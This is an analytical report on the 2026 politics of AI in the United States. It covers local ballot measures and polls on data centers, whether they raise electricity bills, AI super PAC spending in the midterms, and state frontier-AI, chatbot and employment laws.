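On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side against development won 40. The count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | 3 full bans, 8 partial bans, 4 rezonings in Wilmington, 2 zoning measures and 4 others |
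| Illinois | 7 | Advisory questions, with no legal force |
| Maine | 4 | 3 six-month moratoriums and 1 partial ban |
| Kansas | 3 | Partial bans |
| California, Florida | 1 each | Full bans |
| Nevada | 1 | Whether to allow data centers in part of Boulder City (voters said no) |
| New Jersey | 1 | Advisory question |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Voter approval for a large project in Janesville |
| North Dakota | 1 | Review of large developments in Harwood (the one loss for the restricting side) |

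Lundry, who built a tracker for election night, counts 46 of 47. Both lists have 13 measures in which a "yes" favored data centers, so the difference is in the measures to restrict them. Comparing the lists by type suggests that the six extra measures were four temporary pauses in Maine, one ban and one advisory vote. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that Maine doesn't report results for local questions, which makes its measures easy to miss.

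*The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, gives a third figure, 44 of 47. It also reports that all but one measure passed and that officials were still counting eight, so the 44 is probably a partial count. "Passed" is also inaccurate for the 13 cases in which opponents won because voters rejected a measure.

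These results don't show that nearly every American town would vote against data centers, because opponents had already organized in many of these places and the 47 contests drew only about 260,000 votes in total. Nine of Ballotpedia's 41 measures were advisory, and the four in Wilmington concerned a single project. But most of the votes weren't close. In Lundry's count, the side favoring restrictions received a median of about 77% of the vote.

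The margin depended on the type of measure. The side favoring restrictions averaged 81% on advisory questions, 79% on specific projects and 78% on outright bans, but only 51% on five procedural measures that didn't mention data centers. In one of those five, in Harwood, where only 430 people voted, about three-quarters rejected a proposal to require a public hearing and an outside review for large industrial projects. They may have been opposing red tape for industry in general more than supporting data centers.

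Opponents won in both Republican and Democratic areas. Alhambra, in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, voted 83% for its ban, with some ballots left to count. Morgan County, Illinois, which Trump carried easily in 2024, voted 88% for restrictions, and Wilmington is in a strongly Republican county. This fits Persily's impression that party made little difference, but three examples can't establish it. To test it, we would need to compare the data center vote with the vote in a partisan race, precinct by precinct.

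### Opposition by party

Polls let us compare the parties more directly. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 71% of adults opposed a local AI data center. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* gives party figures from the summer, and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* covers a July poll by Public First for Politico. The table also includes the CBS News exit poll.

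| Poll | Date (2026) | Answer counted | Dem. % | Ind. % | Rep. % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Jones | March 2–18 | Strongly oppose an AI data center in their area | 56 | 48 | 39 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Oppose new data centers in their area | 69 | 53 | 54 |
| Public First, reported by Washington Examiner | July | Oppose one within 3 miles of home | 53 (Harris voters) | – | 33 (Trump voters) |
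| CBS News exit poll, reported by Lundry | November | Oppose one in their community | 87 | 78 | 62 |

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans in every poll, by 15 to 25 points. Most Republicans are opposed too, except in the Public First poll, perhaps because it asked about a site 3 miles away, which sounds less alarming than one in "your community." Opposition also grew over the year before the midterms. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* cites an August survey in which 4% of voters strongly supported a data center near them, down from 13% a year earlier.

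The parties are further apart on the environment. In a survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). But AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) also found broader public concern about electricity prices, power outages and water, along with support for rules on data center development.

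Some of this opposition is about location. In a Stockton University poll cited by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Yet ABC News reports that about two-thirds of adults opposed building new data centers anywhere in the United States, so many people object to more than having one nearby.

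### Why people object

In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% named pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, land or other aspects of local life, and a similar share named economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself.

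In an October survey by TrueDot.ai, which Lundry reports, electricity bills were the most common objection, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water at 13%. OpenAI paid for that survey, and the company might prefer objections about bills, which it can address with money, to objections about its products. But the two surveys also differed in how the question was asked and were taken six months apart, so their results may not conflict.

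Noise and water use affect some places much more than others. Noise from cooling fans and backup generators bothers the nearest households most. A data center that cools its computers by evaporating water can use a great deal of it, while one that recirculates water in a closed loop needs less but usually uses more electricity. A developer who chooses a closed loop to satisfy residents worried about water use may therefore draw more complaints from those worried about the grid.

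Tax breaks were the issue in Port Washington, Wisconsin. In April, its voters decided by about two to one to require a public vote before the city grants large developments tax incremental financing, which uses the extra property tax from a project to pay some of its costs. In *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) calls the measure the first of its kind. An opponent quoted by the radio station WVBO put the city's tax benefits for a local data center campus at $458 million. The measure restricted future aid but did not stop that campus.

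It is harder to tell how much people oppose data centers because they dislike AI. In the Gallup survey, 71% opposed a local AI data center and 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, so general dislike of big projects nearby can't be the whole explanation. Mills writes that some people in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether these "soulless" buildings would expand surveillance or help companies collect personal data. But dislike of AI can't easily explain why opposition grew so quickly in 2026, since Annenberg's figures on AI's effect on the country hardly changed in those months.

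Other people object to having no say. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat from Massachusetts, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that officials were making decisions "for the company, not for the community." In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, and 23% said that the data centers themselves had.

### Whether data centers raise electricity bills

In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. The evidence on whether data centers raise prices is mixed. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that prices had tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew more. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated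 that data centers had added about $9.3 billion to one year's capacity costs, which are payments that keep enough power plants available for times of high demand.

Both findings can be right, because a new customer shares the cost of the existing grid but may also require new equipment. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost of the system and *Q* is the electricity it sells, a data center lowers the average fixed cost per unit when

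$$\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta Q} < \frac{F}{Q}$$

Here *ΔF* is the extra yearly cost of serving the data center and *ΔQ* is the extra electricity it buys. In an invented example, a power company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its average fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average falls to about 9.2 cents if serving the data center adds $100 million a year, stays the same if it adds $200 million, and rises to about 11.7 cents if it adds $400 million. The example leaves out fuel, which can also become more expensive when demand rises.

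Data centers can raise bills, as opponents say, but they don't always. The risk is highest where the grid has little spare capacity and regulators spread the new costs over all customers. Wiser and colleagues studied price changes up to 2024, so their results may not hold for the larger data centers proposed since then. Regulators can protect households by making data centers pay for the equipment they need.

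A local ban may do little to keep electricity bills down. If Ruth and her neighbors in Indiana stop the data center, and the developer builds it in the next county served by the same power company, her bill could rise by just as much. She would still avoid the noise and keep the farmland.

### Blocked projects and statewide moratoria

Researchers count stopped projects in different ways. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites yearly figures from Heatmap, a climate news site. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Relae. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts blocked and delayed projects together, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

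| Count by | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2023 | Canceled after local opposition | 2 | – |
| Heatmap | 2024 | Canceled after local opposition | 6 | – |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled after local opposition | 25 | – |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
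| Relae | July–September 2025 | Canceled after local opposition | 7 | – |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Cancellations have clearly increased, but we can't add these figures together or read the last three quarters as one trend. Delayed projects may still open, but headlines can count them as blocked, as the $68 billion total in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) does. Data Center Watch's figures fell between the first and second quarters. Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back* acknowledges that part of the longer rise reflects the larger number of proposals.

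Local governments stopped most of the projects in Relae's latest count. They formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new large data centers, lasting up to a year. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed a bill to do this, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted without it. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that state officials are to use the time to write rules protecting residents and the environment. Earlier in the year, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and legislators from both parties proposed moratoria in 14 states.

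In Texas, Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the grid during an energy audit before losing the governor's race. More restrictions may follow. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoria on data center construction.

### The case for building them

A data center can bring property tax revenue, construction work and new infrastructure to a town. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of supporters mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Tax revenue may be the stronger argument, because data centers employ few people for their size once construction ends. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them. A town that gives up most of the tax to attract a developer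 will gain much less.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says restrictions can also discourage other investment. After voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, the coalition's state policy director told Governing that the vote signaled that the area was "closed for business." The developer had already withdrawn in March. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, opposed a nationwide ban because some parts of the country need economic development. Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor."

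These benefits are a good reason to let towns decide for themselves, since a declining factory town may want the revenue more than a wealthy suburb does. Who should pay for new power plants is a separate question, because those costs can fall on people in towns that receive none of the tax revenue.

### What the opposition achieves

Local opposition has probably slowed AI only a little so far. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had been late, but the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. US data center construction did fall for the first time since 2020, but *U.S. Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) points to power shortages as well as permit problems. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis accept that some projects are late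 or canceled but dispute claims that half the capacity planned for 2026 is behind schedule. When a project is canceled, the company may build elsewhere, so the computing capacity isn't necessarily lost.

Statewide moratoria could have a larger effect. Slade and colleagues say that newly elected governors who support such moratoria threaten 41% of the US data centers awaiting construction. This is an advocacy outlet's estimate, and the governors may not keep their promises or may exempt projects already under way.

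There is some evidence that developers can build elsewhere. Most cancellations in 2025 were in states on the PJM grid, such as Virginia and Indiana, while Texas had many projects and no cancellations over local opposition, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. This doesn't show that the canceled projects moved to Texas. To test that, researchers would need to follow individual developers after a town turned them down. Moving becomes harder as more states adopt restrictions.

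Opposition can win better terms from developers who still want to build. Perry, Ohio, now requires a financial guarantee from developers of very large data centers who want certain tax breaks. Grove City, Ohio, adopted enforceable standards for a project's impact on the community, along with a public vote on the largest developments. Many of Ohio's bans apply only above 25 megawatts, so smaller data centers can still open. In Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, voters were more receptive to data centers that ran on clean energy.

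Blocking a data center does little about the fear of losing a job to AI, because an insurance company in Ohio can replace its clerks with software that runs in Texas or Norway. It also wouldn't give Ruth the law she wants on chatbots and teenagers. And it does little about the fear that people will lose control of powerful AI, unless restrictions become so widespread that companies run short of computing power.

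If by control people mean a say in what happens to their town, a local vote can give it to them. Lundry attributes the landslides to voters being able to reject a data center but not grocery prices. People angry about AI may likewise focus on the one decision that local officials can make. Winning could teach them to organize for state or federal laws, or they could be satisfied once the developer leaves.

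## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Residents can sometimes vote down a data center themselves, but they mostly depend on elected officials for state and federal AI laws. In 2026, AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who was elected. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about regulation.

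### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a campaign finance tracker run by the technology writer Molly White.

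Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its main known backer is Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

The table compares the two networks. The fundraising totals are the networks' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending figures come from Citation Needed and its companion page, *Public First*.

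| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Raised, including affiliates | over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races by early December | $23.3 million in 14 races by October 22 |

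Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The condition may make little practical difference, because if the gift pays for policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Public First Action supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised by the end of September. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so voters can't find out who paid for much of the advertising in favor of AI safety. Build American AI also keeps its donors secret.

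White told WYSU (2026) that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Some critics suspect the rules Anthropic favors would help its business.

The $79 million doesn't include races for state office, where the industry has also been active. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta had put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two more super PACs, one for each party. State campaigns are usually cheaper than races for Congress, so the same money can have more effect there.

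Some reports combine campaign money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a combined total of $250 million, about $170 million of which was crypto money. The two are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz is a major backer of both industries' super PACs, and Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, the largest crypto network.

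### How the money is meant to work

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a crypto group that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the plan as building up a huge fund, spending it on allies in both parties and punishing candidates who want stricter rules. Punishing a few candidates may be enough to deter other legislators who hear about it. In 2024, Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

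Leading the Future used this threat sparingly. It spent $8.2 million against Democrats, almost all of it against one candidate in New York, and nothing against Republicans. The other $29.4 million went to supporting candidates.

The advertisements often have little to do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that before the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto super PACs mostly promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their own industries. We can learn almost nothing about what voters think of AI from a candidate's win after a campaign like this, although the winner still knows who paid for the ads.

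A network can also make itself look powerful by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Its overall win rate is

$$w = s \times w_s + (1 - s) \times w_c$$

where *s* is the share of its races that were safe, *w_s* is its win rate in those races and *w_c* is its win rate in competitive ones. In White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake's side won all 74 of the races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Safe races made up 80% of the total, so the overall rate comes to 91%, although Fairshake did only slightly better than a coin toss when the result was in doubt. A Fairshake spokesman advertised a rate of about 92%.

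Leading the Future had a similar record in the primaries. It had supported 26 candidates who had already faced a primary, and 25 of them had won, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office in July.

### The record in competitive races

White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 of the 16 competitive races where AI or crypto groups had spent money. AI groups had spent in nine of them. The table leaves out crypto money.

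| Race | AI group and spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, at least $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
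| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost in November |
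| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |

Outside North Carolina, where AI groups spent on both sides, the side with AI money won two of eight races, or 25%, far below Leading the Future's 96% win rate in the primaries.

But party alone predicts these results better than AI money does. A Democrat ran in eight of the nine races and won all eight. In the ninth, in Nebraska, Ricketts beat an independent. Public First supported both winners and losers, and its losing candidate in Alabama was a Republican. Nine races are too few to separate the effect of AI money from the effect of party.

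Leading the Future took little part in these contests. At the end of October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become, but spending on safe seats could also be a way to reward allies.

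### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight over AI took place in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. Other groups that favor AI safety brought the total spent in his support to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

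Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centers. An article on the website of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, quotes a commentator who thought Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. On election night, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

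Both leading candidates wanted stricter rules, so the result can't show whether voters wanted them. Bores lost despite $19 million of outside support. The effect of the $8.2 million spent on attacks is less clear. The attacks may have lost Bores votes, but they also made Bores famous as the candidate the AI industry feared. Public First's organizers said anger at attacks like these had helped them raise money.

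Spending by the industry's groups also made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). If Culpepper is right that business does best when voters aren't watching, that publicity may have hurt the industry more than defeating one candidate helped it.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, than on any other competitive race in November. Its Republican arm had earlier spent about $374,000 supporting Lindsey Graham for the seat, according to Citation Needed. Published totals for spending in support of Darline Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, partly because some were compiled before all the late spending had been reported. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC that the network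 set up to help candidates who support data centers. It started running ads only in mid-October.

Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" in ads that linked data centers to Trump and the cost of living. Andrews won, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) described the result as one of the most shocking Senate upsets of the night.

This race is the best evidence that being associated with AI hurt a candidate, because one side made data centers a central line of attack and the other had AI money behind it. But Democrats also won Senate seats from Republicans in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists no AI super PAC spending, so Andrews could have won on the same national swing. To tell whether the ads mattered, researchers would need to know whether Andrews gained more than other Democrats in similar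 states, and whether the gains were larger where more people saw the ads.

### The Ohio Senate race

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost an Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after the crypto industry had spent heavily against him. In 2026, he ran for the state's other seat, and crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him and help the Republican, Jon Husted, the most the industry had ever spent on one race. Brown won, but this wasn't AI money, so his win doesn't show that AI super PACs failed in Ohio.

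Data centers were still an issue in the campaign. In one ad, Brown told voters in Wood County, the site of a very large data center, that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had tried to answer this kind of attack with the Ratepayer Protection Act, an unsuccessful bill to stop companies from passing the cost of grid upgrades for data centers on to households and small businesses.

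Brown faced the same industry in 2024 and 2026. He lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat. He won in 2026, which was a good year for Democrats. His victory suggests that the national mood may explain much of his 2024 defeat, although he also had a different opponent that year.

### Whether voters punished supporters of AI

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Newsweek tried to support a similar claim with a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time the article appeared, 13 were rated as boosters.

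Newsweek's figure of 87% is correct, and the article names all 13. Its Senate figures are less reliable. It describes two of five defeated Republican senators as "60 percent," but the correct figure is 40%. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate, which leaves Husted as the only defeated senator the article names as a booster on the scorecard. The article seems to reach 60% by adding Graham, whom it includes because of AI spending rather than a score.

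The House figure has a bigger problem, because Newsweek doesn't report how many winning Republicans were boosters. If nearly all House Republicans are boosters, nearly all the losers will be too, even if no voter cares about AI. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran for re-election and 15 lost, including 13 boosters. The table shows how the meaning of that result depends on the share of boosters among the winners.

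| Boosters among the winners | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost | Chance of 13 or more boosters among the 15 losers if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 3% |
| 80% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 41% |
| 87% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 69% |

In the first row, boosters were four times as likely to lose as other Republicans, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. In the last row, boosters did no worse than anyone else. The scorecard's averages aren't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so support for data centers is common among Republicans. The parties were close on the other four subjects.

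Newsweek's count was also early. Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Mike Lawler of New York lost their seats too, and neither is among the 13. If Newsweek had not yet included them in its 15 and neither is a booster, the share falls from 13 of 15 to 13 of 17, or 76%.

Then there is the national swing. In The Bench's *RE* (2026), a memo on the results, the Democratic group counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least 10 points. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, put the Democrats' result at a little over four points better than public information had suggested. In a year like this, Republicans in close districts lose whatever their record on AI. A fair test would compare boosters only with other Republicans in similar districts:

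$$\text{effect of an AI record} = \text{swing against boosters} - \text{swing against other Republicans}$$

If AI boosters did 7 points worse than in the previous election and similar Republicans did 6 points worse, the boosters' record on AI could explain about 1 point of their decline. Even that might be an overestimate, because boosters may also be more loyal to Trump, and some voters may have been punishing them for that.

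Democratic strategists evidently thought opposing data centers would win votes. Democratic campaigns and allied outside groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. That is more than all the AI super PACs spent on federal races. Many of these ads were probably about more than AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption," and that data centers combined the two because builders received tax breaks while voters paid higher electric bills. Yet the Democrats who focused on such ads tended to do worse, according to Reason.

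The claim that voters punished AI's supporters is plausible for some races, especially in South Carolina, but Newsweek's numbers don't establish it. Few people chose a candidate because of AI alone, though some votes may have changed because voters saw data centers as one more example of high costs.

### What the networks concluded, and what legislators could

Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That fairly describes Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina. It is a less fair description of the election as a whole, because Leading the Future had mostly stayed out of close races and, by Fortune's count, most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Public First had also lost the year's most expensive AI contest, in New York.

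Leading the Future issued a cautious statement on the night of its victory in the New York primary, which didn't mention Bores and said the group supported "strong and smart guardrails." In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network could still point to its record in the primaries and to the many allies it now has in safe seats. If those allies help pass a law that overrides state rules, its donors may think the money was well spent.

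The industry's threat to legislators voting on AI bills may have been weaker than it looked. Leading the Future, its largest network, seriously attacked only one congressional candidate in the election, and the winner of that race also wanted AI safety rules. But legislators in safe seats have more to fear from a primary than from a general election, and few would want to face $8 million of attack ads in one. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, enough to repeat the New York campaign twice.

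A Republican in a close district has different reasons to be careful. AI money didn't save Graham, and publicly supporting data centers can give an opponent an easy ad. They could reasonably insist that data centers pay their own electricity costs, but Husted's defeat suggests this may not be enough.

Voting for a frontier AI safety law may not win votes. The best-known campaign attacks in November were about data centers, tax breaks and electric bills. In the primary that most directly tested the politics of AI safety, the two leading candidates agreed on the issue.

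## What legislatures and the White House have done

States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Over the same period, Congress passed only a few narrow measures. The states' pace has slowed slightly from 2025, when they had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1. They had also enacted 28 laws on data centers, compared with 27 a year earlier, even though opposition to data centers had grown a great deal. These totals count a law that orders a study the same as a law that bans a product, so we also need to look at what the main laws require and what their sponsors gave up to pass them.

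### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already removed the criminal penalties and a proposed agency for frontier models.

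Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could make people feel safe while smaller models did harm. Partly because of this dispute, state legislators turned from liability to transparency, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of later bills in California, New York and Michigan described.

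A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it, because it banned companies from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and cut the fines. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cites a law firm's notice that the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

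| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's decision | Veto, September 2024 | Signature, September 2025 | Signature, December 2025 |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
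| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What sponsors gave up | A new agency, criminal penalties | Outside audits | The ban on risky releases, fines of up to $30 million |

Without outside audits, both states depend heavily on what the companies tell them. The laws also define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It must involve deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Thousands of separate frauds committed with a model's help might not qualify, however large the total loss. California is still working out how to apply SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

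### State laws on children, chatbots and work

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Most of the law took effect in January 2026, but FPF's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) shows that companies don't have to start reporting to the state until July 2027.

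Other states followed. Washington's HB 2225 requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups. Engine also notes that Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots built into other platforms. Another 2026 law, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, only ordered a study.

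California went further in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. These laws don't directly protect teenagers in Indiana, where Ruth lives, but a company may decide it is simpler to apply California's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for the state.

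On September 30, Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, the first state ban on firing decisions made by AI alone (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). He had vetoed an earlier version, sponsored by unions, in October 2025. The law still lets employers use software to recommend whom to fire, so managers could weaken it by approving every recommendation without much thought. Other states have also moved beyond telling workers about AI. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) describes new requirements for audits and reports on AI in employment, and says that health care dominated the year's AI legislation.

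Colorado, however, weakened its law. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

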